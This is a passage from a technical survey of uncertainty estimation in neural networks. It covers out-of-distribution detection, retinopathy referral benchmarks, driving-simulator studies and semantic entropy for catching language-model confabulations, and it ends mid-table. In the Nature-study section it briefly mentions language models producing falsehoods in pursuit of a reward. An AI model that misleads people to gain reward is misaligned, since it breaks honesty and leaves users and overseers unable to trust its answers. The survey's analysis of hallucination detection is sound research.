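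Scores based on the softmax output also performed poorly on ambiguous images. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct and the network is rightly uncertain, even though the photographs are in-distribution. When Li and colleagues compared only these images with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was around 0.6. This comparison deliberately uses the hardest in-distribution images, and it is mainly evidence against measures of total uncertainty. The BALD score should in principle be unaffected by such ambiguity, but in practice it correlates closely with the aleatoric estimate, so it may have the same problem.

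The networks also had low uncertainty on some OOD images. On a class of striped textures, all the softmax-based scores performed close to chance, because the networks were about as confident about stripes as about ordinary ImageNet photographs.

To measure how many OOD images a working detector would miss, Li and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. A detector based on the highest softmax probability missed 66.5% of the OOD images on average across 14 models and three OOD datasets. Detectors based on three related scores also missed over 60%. Larger models did better. On ImageNet-OOD, the detectors missed 83% to 86% of images with a small residual network and 45% to 56% with the largest model, depending on the score.

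A detector can have a miss rate this high and still have a respectable AUROC. The table shows how the two are related when the scores of familiar and OOD inputs follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | OOD inputs missed when 95% of familiar inputs are accepted |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 68% |
| 0.90 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 5% |

If a hospital can have a radiologist check only one ordinary scan in 20, it would need a detector with an AUROC of about 0.99 to catch 95% of unfamiliar scans.

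Li and colleagues found the same pattern in language. They tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar pairs. At the same threshold, the detector missed at least 95% of pairs from a dataset based on image captions. But those pairs use the same three labels, and the model may well have judged many of them correctly. If so, its confidence was justified, and the misses show that confidence is a poor detector of new data, not that it is a poor measure of ignorance.

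They also tried to fix the approach by including some OOD images in training. Teaching the network to be uncertain about these images improved detection of most new classes, but reduced accuracy by over 10% on shifted images that it should still have classified. Adding an explicit "other" class helped only with objects similar to those in that class. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", classified bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters or mice.

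### Unlimited data and a narrowing posterior

Li and colleagues argued that Bayesian methods do not avoid these problems, even though epistemic uncertainty is supposed to grow away from the training data. In their thought experiment, a model receives unlimited in-distribution data. Its posterior narrows to a single setting of the weights, so all the sampled models agree and the BALD score is zero for every input. This includes OOD inputs, such as a cat shown to a model trained on dogs, so even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty cannot be a perfect OOD detector.

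To illustrate the argument, they took a network trained on ImageNet, kept its features fixed, and trained only a final linear layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. They approximated that layer's posterior with a Gaussian. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network with no posterior.

The argument assumes that familiar data eventually determine every weight. This is reasonable for a linear layer on fixed features, but not for every network, as the weights attached to MNIST's black corner pixels showed. Whether the assumption holds for the earlier two-weight model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, depends on the training inputs. When every training input is exactly (1, 1), the standard deviation at the unfamiliar input (1, −1) stays at 1.41 however many examples there are. A second case keeps the same prior and noise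 but varies the inputs slightly, so that half are (1.1, 0.9) and half are (0.9, 1.1).

| Training examples | Standard deviation at (1, 1) | Standard deviation at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

If the relationship is linear, a model trained on a million examples has practically learned the answer at (1, −1), so its low uncertainty there is correct. But that input is still as far from the training data as it was at the start. More data should therefore lower a measure of ignorance but not a measure of unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues are right about this, and the point holds even when the data is finite.

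Their stronger conclusion, that epistemic uncertainty becomes worse at OOD detection as familiar data accumulate, is less well supported. In the table, the standard deviation at the unfamiliar input is always about ten times that at the familiar one, so ranking by epistemic uncertainty would still work. Li and colleagues illustrated their experiment with the highest averaged softmax probability, which reflects total uncertainty. As the epistemic part of that total shrinks, differences in label ambiguity outweigh it. The experiment therefore does not show that the BALD score would rank inputs badly, although very small differences are hard to estimate from a handful of sampled models.

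### Comparisons that favour epistemic scores

Epistemic scores separate many pairs of datasets, whether or not they measure epistemic uncertainty. In their 2025 comparison of loss-based measures, Hofman and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and calculated three epistemic scores from the same ensembles. The table gives the AUROC for each score.

| OOD dataset | BALD score | Squared-error version | Zero-one version |
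|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

The BALD score was also best with MC dropout and with a Laplace approximation. The zero-one version came last every time, although in the same paper it was the best at choosing data to label. Validating epistemic scores by labelling would therefore select the formula that does worst at OOD detection. Hofman and colleagues cited Li and colleagues' criticism and warned that AUROC depends on the kind of shift as well as the quality of the measure.

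Ensembles also clearly beat a single network on far OOD images in the *probly* benchmark. But under the bell-curve assumption, the ImageNet ensemble, with an AUROC of 0.820, would still miss about 64% of OOD images at the 95% threshold. That is close to the miss rates Li and colleagues reported, so the disagreement is mainly about whether the numbers justify the conclusions drawn from them.

Mucsányi and colleagues tested 19 methods on 13 tasks and found that different methods suited different tasks. Mahalanobis distance, their best detector of corrupted images, could not distinguish correct from incorrect predictions on ordinary images, and its scores were unrelated to how much human labellers disagreed. Evidential methods, in which one network directly outputs a distribution over class probabilities, were best at ranking wrong predictions as more uncertain than correct ones. But their classifiers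 were less accurate, so they lost this advantage when the task was to abstain on doubtful images and classify the rest correctly. Laplace approximation and temperature scaling did much better on calibration than on ranking wrong predictions above correct ones.

Performance was somewhat correlated across most of these tasks, but OOD detection was an exception. Even for OOD detection, scores based on disagreement between sampled models were often not the best choice. One method that shares most of its weights between ensemble members performed only as well as an ordinary network when Mucsányi and colleagues used its epistemic score instead of its best-performing one. They concluded that there is no general-purpose uncertainty, and that engineers should specify a task before choosing an estimate.

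The later *probly* results fit this conclusion. Evidential methods were among the worst at OOD detection. DUQ was worse than a plain softmax network at detecting OOD images but came close to the ensembles at choosing CIFAR-10 images to label.

### A valid detector and a valid measure of ignorance

An OOD detector is valid if it reliably separates familiar inputs from the OOD inputs a system will meet in use, whereas a measure of epistemic uncertainty is valid if it is high where a lack of data makes the model's predictions worse than they could be. The dog-breed website mainly needs a detector, since any breed it names for a cat will be wrong. A hospital that buys a new scanner needs to know which scans the network will get wrong, and a detector may flag every scan as unfamiliar.

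Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional problem to show how far these aims can diverge. They knew the true curve, the noise and the density of the training data, so they could calculate the ideal score for each task and see which 20% of inputs it would flag. The ideal OOD detector flagged the region with few training examples. The ideal score for avoiding errors flagged the noisiest region, and the ideal measure of reducible error flagged places where the fitted curve was wrong. The ideal score for active learning flagged a different set of inputs. All these scores were exact, so better estimation would not remove the differences.

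One alternative to OOD detection is to test whether uncertainty predicts errors. Guerin and colleagues recommended this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* for runtime monitors, which block unsafe predictions in critical systems. They found that good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors by OOD detection does not identify the one that catches the most errors.

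Error prediction is closer to what a safety system needs, but it doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty. A model is likely to misclassify a digit that could be a 1 or a 7 however much it has learned, so the test favours measures of total uncertainty. It also barely distinguishes current methods. In Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, most had an AUROC within 0.014 of an ordinary network's. More encouragingly for the original safety argument, nearly all the methods trained on ImageNet predicted errors almost as well on heavily corrupted images as on clean ones, even when accuracy had fallen below 25%. On CIFAR-10, however, error prediction got worse as accuracy fell.

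Paplhám and colleagues proposed a test that excludes the loss caused by ambiguous labels. It measures "regret", the difference between a model's expected loss and the lowest possible expected loss on that input. Suppose 80% of people label a blurry image as a cat and 20% as a dog. A model that predicts 50/50 has an expected log loss of 0.693. The best possible prediction, 80/20, has a loss of 0.500, so the regret is 0.193. For a Bayesian model, the BALD score is its expected regret under its own posterior. If half the sampled models predict 80/20 and half predict 20/80, the BALD score is also 0.193. Measured regret therefore provides an external check on the BALD score.

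The check requires many labels for each image. CIFAR-10H provides about 50 human labels for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Paplhám and colleagues treated the label proportions as the true probabilities. They ranked 14 methods by how well their epistemic scores identified high-regret images, and measured how well this ranking correlated with those from other tests. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

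| Ranking compared with the regret ranking | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Regret, after retraining from another random start | 0.93 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 |
| OOD detection, near | 0.18 |
| OOD detection, far | 0.04 |
| Active learning | 0.18 |

A method's success at OOD detection was thus almost no indication of how well it identified reducible error. The correlation between the two was higher with two other loss functions, at 0.22 to 0.53, and on a dataset of faces labelled by apparent age, at 0.64 for near OOD images and 0.47 for far ones.

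The regret test also has an important gap because it covers only familiar images. A photograph of a cat has no correct probability distribution over dog breeds, so nobody can calculate a breed classifier's regret on it. A method could rank familiar images poorly and still give cats a high uncertainty score. The low correlations show that OOD detection cannot replace a test of reducible error on ordinary inputs, but they do not rule it out as a test of whether a method detects unfamiliar ones.

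Label acquisition tests whether a model learns from the examples on which its predictions are uncertain, but it does not measure regret either. Paplhám and colleagues used the true regret to choose which images to label in a collection of specialist image datasets. This worked about as well as random choice or worse, and standard scores such as predictive entropy generally did better. Labelling a high-regret image may correct the prediction for that image without improving many others.

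The most direct way to test an approximate posterior is to compare it with a known one. For small problems, a Gaussian process or a long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can provide the reference posterior. Such comparisons showed that dropout does not become more uncertain in gaps between data points, a failure that AUROCs on photographs had not revealed. However, they test only how close the approximation is, and even a close approximation can predict badly, as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's did on corrupted photographs.

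## Trials in medical imaging and driving

Selective prediction is a direct test of the original safety argument. Gal and his colleagues have tried it on photographs of the eye and, in several forms, on simulated cars.

### How referral changes the error rate

Suppose a model misreads 100 of 1,000 scans, and a hospital refers the 200 most uncertain to a doctor. If those 200 include 80 of the errors, 20 errors remain among the other 800 scans, and the model's error rate on them is 2.5% instead of 10%. If the uncertainty estimates are uninformative, the 200 include about 20 errors, as a random selection would, and the error rate on the other 800 stays at about 10%.

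The 2.5% doesn't include the doctor's mistakes, and referred scans tend to be hard. The hospital makes 30 errors in total if the doctor misreads 5% of them, and 60 if the doctor misreads 20%. The benchmarks below measure accuracy only on the scans the model keeps.

### The first retinopathy benchmark

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) used 35,126 training images and 53,576 test images from a public competition. Specialists had graded each image from 0 to 4, and the models had to predict whether the grade was 2 or higher, which counts as sight-threatening. Only 19% of the test images were positive, so a model that always predicted a lower grade would be right 81% of the time.

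They also tested the models on images from India, which came from different equipment and a different population. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the images each model kept.

| Method | Original source, none referred | Original source, half referred | India, none referred | India, half referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random referral | 84.2 | 84.8 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| Ordinary network | 84.2 | 86.1 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
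| Mean-field | 84.3 | 88.1 | 77.2 | 81.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6 | 89.9 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| MC dropout | 84.5 | 91.3 | 78.6 | 84.1 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3 | 92.4 | 79.4 | 87.1 |

The methods were about equally accurate before referral, so most of the difference in accuracy after referral comes from the quality of their uncertainty estimates. An ensemble of dropout networks performed best in both settings.

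This ranking contradicted an earlier one from small tables of numerical data, in which mean-field inference ranked well above dropout. Filos and colleagues concluded that years of tuning on such data had favoured methods that do not carry over to real applications. The new ranking agrees better with Ovadia and colleagues' results on the small images of CIFAR-10, where dropout and ensembles also did better than variational inference. However, that test measured calibration, not referral.

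### A different winner on the same Indian images

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, repeated the exercise with a network about ten times larger. They compared six kinds of single network, and ensembles of three networks of each kind, trying more than 400 combinations of settings. They trained the models on American images and tested them on 42,670 American and 2,929 Indian images. Half of the methods appear below, again with the percentage of kept images classified correctly.

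| Method | US, none referred | US, half referred | India, none referred | India, half referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.6 | 95.9 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 | 97.2 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 90.1 |
| MC dropout | 90.9 | 97.4 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 91.6 | 97.8 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| Mean-field | 85.7 | 94.5 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
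| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 87.8 | 95.4 | 87.0 | 93.7 | 94.0 |

On American images, dropout worked much as its advocates hoped. It made 91 errors per 1,000 images, and referring half the images caught 78 of them. On Indian images, it made 132 errors per 1,000, and referring half the images caught about 72, compared with 66 for random referral. The mean-field ensemble made 130 errors per 1,000 Indian images, and referring half caught about 98.

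In 2019, referral had improved the ensemble of dropout networks by almost eight percentage points on Indian images, but in the later study it gave less than half a point. The network, the image processing and the tuning had all changed, and any of them could explain the difference. A hospital could not have used the American results, or even the earlier study of the same Indian dataset, to choose the right method for the Indian images.

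Band and colleagues improved both accuracy and the benefit of referral by using a small set of labelled Indian images to choose each method's settings, without training on them. This only helps a hospital that knows where it will use the model and can get labelled images from there.

They judged that, for most methods, referring Indian images by uncertainty was no better than referring them at random. They based this on the AUROC for the diagnosis, which measures how well a model ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones. After half the images were referred, it fell for nine of the 12 methods, including dropout, where it went from 0.940 to 0.874. But accuracy rose for all 12, whereas random referral would on average change neither measure.

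Referring uncertain cases can raise accuracy while lowering the AUROC. For example, a model might score 100 diseased and 100 healthy eyes. It gives five of the diseased eyes a lower probability of disease than any healthy eye, 45 a probability near 1, and the other 50 a probability of 0.60. It gives 50 of the healthy eyes a probability near 0 and the other 50 a probability of 0.55. The model therefore classifies all 100 eyes scored at 0.55 or 0.60 as diseased, and it has an accuracy of 72.5% and an AUROC of 0.95. Referring those 100 uncertain eyes raises accuracy to 95% but lowers the AUROC to 0.90, because the five confident misses are now among 50 diseased eyes instead of 100. The fall in AUROC is a reason to worry about confident misses, but it does not show that referral was useless.

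The models' uncertainty estimates also failed to show that the Indian images were unfamiliar. When Band and colleagues used predictive entropy to distinguish them from American images, dropout had an AUROC of 0.376 and no method exceeded 0.524. Ten of the 12 methods were below 0.5, so they tended to give the Indian images lower uncertainty. A clinic that set an uncertainty threshold on American data and referred every scan above it would therefore probably refer a smaller share of the Indian images, even though dropout makes more errors on them.

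### Disease more severe than any in training

In a second test, Band and colleagues trained the models on eyes with no more than moderate disease and tested them on 3,524 images of severe or very advanced disease. All the test images showed disease, so accuracy is the share of cases a model detected. The dropout model detected 86.4% of cases with no referrals and 99.5% of the cases it kept after referring half. The same change raised accuracy from 74.4% to 93.2% for an ordinary network and from 74.5% to 89.8% for a deep ensemble.

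An ensemble of Radial networks, the method Farquhar and colleagues had designed to fix mean-field training, had the lowest accuracy after referral, at 58.0%. But it was the best of the 12 at detecting that severe cases differed from the training data, with an AUROC of 0.797. Dropout was the worst at this, with 0.349. Anyone choosing a method by its out-of-distribution detection would therefore have picked the worst one for referral, because severe disease can differ from the training data and still be easy to diagnose. Radial networks also did much worse here on ordinary American images than in their original paper, with a diagnostic AUROC of 0.832 instead of 0.943, which is another sign that results depend heavily on the set-up.

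All these referrals used total uncertainty. The benchmarks therefore test whether averaging over sampled models improves the ranking of errors, not whether the BALD score isolates the model's lack of knowledge.

### Passing uncertainty along a chain

In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), McAllister, Gal and colleagues divided a self-driving car's software into three stages. Perception identifies what is around the car, prediction forecasts how other road users will move, and a decision stage chooses the car's path. They argued that each stage should pass on probabilities instead of its single best guess.

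In their example, an oncoming car is about to turn across the self-driving car's path, but perception fails to recognise its flashing indicator. Suppose perception gives a 30% chance that the indicator is on, and that cars turn 90% of the time with the indicator on and 5% of the time without it. If perception passes on only its best guess, "off", the predicted chance of a turn is 5%. If it passes on the probability, the prediction is

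0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305

A 30.5% chance of a turn is a good reason to slow down if the figure is roughly right, but the example was hypothetical and McAllister and colleagues ran no experiment. They acknowledged that passing many samples from stage to stage may be too slow for a moving car, and that errors from each stage's approximations could accumulate. They also wanted engineers to judge each component by its effect on crashes, comfort and journey efficiency, since a car designed only to minimise collisions would never move.

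### Predicting crashes in a simulator

Later experiments replaced the chain with a single network that turns camera images directly into steering angles. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) trained such a network with dropout on 24,496 images from a driving simulator. It chose among 200 steering angles and crashed up to once per lap on average. For each image, they ran 128 passes through the network and computed the BALD score, fast enough to keep up with the simulator's six images per second.

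The score tended to peak between one and five seconds before a crash. At three seconds, the best threshold caught 73% of crashes and gave a false alarm in 28% of normal cases. The simulated car travelled at about 15 miles per hour, so it covered about 20 metres in three seconds.

That false-alarm rate would be a serious problem in ordinary driving. If one moment in 1,000 precedes a crash, only about one alarm in 380 would be genuine, and drivers would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Michelmore and colleagues called their results preliminary and planned to test other speeds.

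Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) had the car act on the warning in a follow-up, *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, which used CARLA, a more realistic simulator. They defined decision confidence as the probability that a sampled model's steering angle is close to the chosen one. The car slowed and alerted the operator when confidence fell below 0.7, and braked and asked the operator to take over when it fell below 0.6. It also slowed when the BALD score was high.

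They estimated safety by repeated simulation. To be within θ of the true probability of a safe run, except with probability γ, the number of runs must exceed

(1 / 2θ²) × log(2/γ)

With both set to 0.05, this takes 738 runs. For a car approaching an unfamiliar obstacle from 40 metres away, the stopping rule raised the estimated probability of safety from 0.00 to 0.90, with an error margin of 0.05. In the familiar version of the scene, the car stayed safe and never stopped unnecessarily. The improvement with the unfamiliar obstacle is the most direct evidence in these driving studies that acting on uncertainty prevents crashes. But Michelmore and colleagues set the warning thresholds after seeing how uncertainty rose in earlier runs towards the same obstacle, so the test is weaker evidence that the rule would work for hazards that hadn't been tried beforehand.

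They also measured how safely three Bayesian controllers, trained only in clear conditions, drove through a roundabout in different weather. Only dropout scored perfectly in the training weather, but its overall safety score fell from 0.87 to 0.58 when they included rain. Mean-field inference scored 0.91. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which in principle approximates the posterior best, scored 0.77 because its steering varied widely and more often took the car outside the safe area. A better approximation to the posterior did not guarantee better behaviour here or on corrupted photographs.

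### Planning for the pessimistic case

Stopping is not always safe, so a car also needs a way to choose a sensible path when its models disagree. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained an ensemble of models to imitate an expert driver. Given a scene x, model k assigns a probability density q_k(y | x) to each possible path y, which is high if the expert would probably have driven that way. Their "robust imitative planning" picks the path with the best worst-case rating:

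chosen path = the y that maximises [ min over k of log q_k(y | x) + log p(goal | y) ]

The second term favours paths that end near the destination. A milder version uses the models' average rating instead of the minimum. Suppose two paths end equally close to the destination and three models rate them as follows.

| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut across the junction | −1 | −1 | −9 | −3.7 | −9 |
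| Follow the curve | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Both Model 1 alone and the average would cut across. The pessimistic rule follows the curve because one model scores cutting across as very unlike the expert's driving.

An adaptive version can also ask for help:

1. Train each model on its own random resample of the expert's driving.
2. At each moment, search for the path with the best combined rating.
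3. Calculate the variance of the models' ratings of that path.
4. If the variance exceeds a threshold, ask the expert for a path, follow it, and update the models with the new example.
5. Otherwise, follow the chosen path.

If every model rated the best available path at −20, the variance would be zero and the car would not ask for help.

All the models were trained in one town in the CARLA simulator and tested on road layouts that were not in the training data. The table shows the percentage of trips that reached the destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

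| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single imitation model | 74 | 70 | 20 | 47 |
| Ensemble, best-case rating | 69 | 75 | 6 | 51 |
| Ensemble, average rating | 84 | 98 | 38 | 65 |
| Ensemble, worst-case rating | 87 | 88 | 42 | 63 |

The best-case planner also uses several models, but it scores each plan by the model that rates it highest. It did little better than a single model on two tasks and worse on the other two, so the gain came from treating disagreement between models as a reason for caution. Using the worst-case score added little, since averaging the scores did about as well. Even the best planner failed on 58% of roundabout trips.

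The ensemble's variance also gave useful warning of crashes four seconds ahead, but the single model's own rating did not. On the hardest tasks, success rose as the adaptive version collected more demonstrations, though Filos and colleagues noted that it needs many of them and can forget what it learned earlier. The "expert" was CARLA's autopilot, the same program that had supplied the training data. It was always ready to respond immediately, whereas a human driver who has been reading a book may need several seconds to understand the road ahead.

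### Referral in clinical screening

The retinopathy benchmarks used stored images, and the crash and roundabout results came from simulators. None of these studies measured whether referral saved patients' sight or prevented injuries on real roads.

AI has since entered routine medical screening, as the title of *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* indicates. Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram and are short of radiologists. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review, describes three ways of adding AI: as an independent second reader, as markings shown to both radiologists, or as triage, which is the only one that resembles selective prediction. An earlier analysis of over a million examinations found AI alone as accurate as one radiologist, but the review cautions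 that the analysis relied mainly on retrospective data or on reader studies with an unusually high share of cancers.

Triage does not require a Bayesian uncertainty estimate. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* describes a mammography scheme in which an AI system scores each woman's risk and two radiologists read the moderate-risk cases. For a calibrated model, a middling risk score is much the same as high predictive entropy, so the scheme is close to the referral rule in the retinopathy benchmarks. It has the same weakness, because a cancer that the system confidently scores as low-risk would not get a second reader.

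The same study simulated a different rule for liver-cancer screening, in which radiologists check the cases where AI models could have missed a cancer, regardless of the models' confidence. Radiologists re-examined the images in which one model found no lesion, and reviewed the cases that a second model would not have recalled for further tests. This cut their workload by 54.5%, with better specificity than the original procedure and no worse sensitivity.

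## Semantic entropy for language models

A retinopathy classifier chooses between two labels, so two probabilities describe its uncertainty, but a language model writes free text and can word the same answer in many ways. A system that refers the model's doubtful answers to a person needs a score that rises when the answers vary in meaning and stays low when they vary only in wording. OATML proposed semantic entropy as such a score.

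### Why token probabilities mislead

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

p(answer | question) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × p(token 3) × …

The entropy of this distribution over answers, the obvious measure of uncertainty, treats different wordings of the same answer as different answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates the problem with the capital of France. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, although the model now gives 90% of its probability to a single meaning. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before calculating the entropy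 reduces it to 0.33.

Longer answers also look less certain, even when each token is equally predictable. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a twenty-token answer 0.12. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the log-probabilities of the tokens instead of adding them up. Kuhn and colleagues noted that this correction has little theoretical justification, and it does not account for paraphrases.

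### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy is entropy computed over the meanings of sampled answers instead of their wordings. It adds up the probabilities of all the wordings that share a meaning, then applies the usual formula:

p(meaning) = Σ p(wording), over all wordings with that meaning

semantic entropy = −Σ p(meaning) log p(meaning)

Nobody can list every possible wording, so the method works from a sample:

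1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Take the answers one by one and compare each with the first member of every existing group. If the two answers entail each other, put the new one in that group. Otherwise start a new group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to one.
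4. Calculate the entropy of those totals.

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers count as having the same meaning only if each entails the other. "She was born in Paris" entails "she was born in France", but not the reverse, so these answers differ in meaning. A second language model judges each pair, and it sees the question as well as the answers because "Paris" alone is not a statement.

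Some commercial models do not reveal their token probabilities. A "discrete" version of the method therefore uses the share of sampled answers in each group. Suppose someone asks where a little-known composer was born, and seven of ten answers mean Vienna, two mean Graz and one means Linz. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.80 nats

If all ten answers mean Graz, the semantic entropy is −(1 × log 1) = 0, the lowest possible score. The score is the same whether or not the composer was born there.

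Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on models of up to 30 billion parameters from OPT, an openly available family of language models. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a passage the model had just read. Just counting the distinct meanings among ten answers gave 0.79 and 0.66. The model's answers had an average of 3.9 distinct meanings on trivia questions it got wrong, compared with 1.9 on those it got right.

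The method uses one unmodified model and needs no examples of right and wrong answers. Kuhn and colleagues chose this design partly because training several large language models to form an ensemble is often too expensive. (Other researchers have put distributions over a language model's weights, or asked the model to state its confidence.)

### Confabulations and the Nature study

"Hallucination" is now used loosely for almost any fluent falsehood from a language model. In their Nature paper *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) restricted their method to confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, changing from one sample to the next. In their example, a model given identical instructions to name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes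 a different one. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* repeats a common explanation that training rewards fluent answers more than well-judged refusals.

Farquhar and colleagues excluded three other kinds of error: false beliefs that a model has consistently learned from bad data, falsehoods it produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They wrote that these have different causes and need separate treatment.

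Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from 2023: three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct. The largest had 70 billion parameters. They took 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic. Some of the datasets supply a passage containing the answer, but the researchers withheld these passages because the models made too few mistakes with them. They used GPT-3.5 to assess whether answers entailed each other, and GPT-4 to assess whether the model's best answer was correct.

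The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | How it scores an answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Entropy over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model sees its sampled answers and judges whether the best one is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Entropy over wordings, corrected for length | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier predicts correctness from the model's internal numbers | 0.687 |

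Semantic entropy performed about equally well across model families and sizes, with AUROC scores of 0.78 to 0.81. Embedding regression, which learns from labelled examples, did worse when those examples came from a different dataset than the test questions. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, which is an advantage when questions are unfamiliar.

In these results, semantic entropy clearly outperformed the alternatives of the time, but it still misses many errors. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for image detectors, a threshold that accepted 95% of right answers would also accept about two-thirds of wrong ones.

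Farquhar and colleagues regarded their figures as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because the test counted every wrong answer, including consistent errors that the method cannot catch. They also inferred that confabulations were a main type of error, because embedding regression can in principle detect other types too, yet it did worse than their method. This second inference is weaker, because the regression learned from only 400 examples per dataset and may have done badly for lack of training data.

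### Checking a biography claim by claim

A paragraph makes many claims, and two versions of it may differ because one discusses a person's family and the other their career. Comparing whole paragraphs would therefore mistake a change of topic for uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by turning each claim back into questions:

1. A language model splits the paragraph into separate factual claims.
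2. For each claim, it writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, without being shown the claim.
4. The method computes the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

They applied this to GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Discrete semantic entropy detected the false claims better than an adapted version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. However, when they discarded the most doubtful 20% or more of the claims, P(True) left a slightly more accurate set. Most of the method's errors came from poorly targeted questions.

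### Reading the score from hidden states

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024), also from OATML, reduced this overhead to almost nothing with probes that use a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers its layers produce while processing text.

To train a probe, the researchers had the model answer a set of questions and recorded one hidden state for each. They then sampled ten more answers to each question, calculated the semantic entropy and labelled it "high" or "low". They chose the threshold that made the scores within each group as similar as possible. They then trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to predict the label from the hidden state. Training doesn't require correct answers, because the labels come from how much the model's own answers vary.

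Some probes could predict semantic entropy from the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, so a system could flag a risky question without generating an answer. Kossen and colleagues found that their probes transferred to new kinds of question better than probes trained to predict correctness. They argued that semantic entropy is a property of the model and should be easier to read from its internals than truth, which depends on the outside world.

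The probes performed worse than the methods that sample many answers. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which builds on the probes, puts the loss at about 10% of precision. The probes are also trained to predict a score that is zero when a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, so they have no obvious way to detect such errors. A probe trained on correctness could in principle detect them.

Long answers give another reason to examine a model's hidden states. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that output probabilities and entropy did not reliably beat guessing at separating true claims from false ones. Han, Band and colleagues, including Gal and Kossen, found that hidden states were highly predictive of factuality in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*. Their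 probes needed one sample and performed about as well as methods that need many.

### Degrees of similarity

Semantic entropy treats two answers as either the same or different, so it cannot represent degrees of similarity. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of temperatures described as "extremely high", "somewhat high" and "moderate", where the first two are closer to each other than to the third.

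Kernel language entropy, which Nikitin, Kossen, Gal and Marttinen introduced in 2024, replaces the groups with graded similarity scores. These fill a table K with a row and a column for each of n answers, where 1 means identical. The uncertainty is the von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum physics:

entropy = −Σ λ log λ, where the λ are the eigenvalues of K/n

The eigenvalues act like the probabilities of separate meanings. Suppose five of ten answers are "extremely high", the other five are "somewhat high", and the similarity between the two phrases is s. The only nonzero eigenvalues are then (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2.

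| Similarity s | Eigenvalues | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
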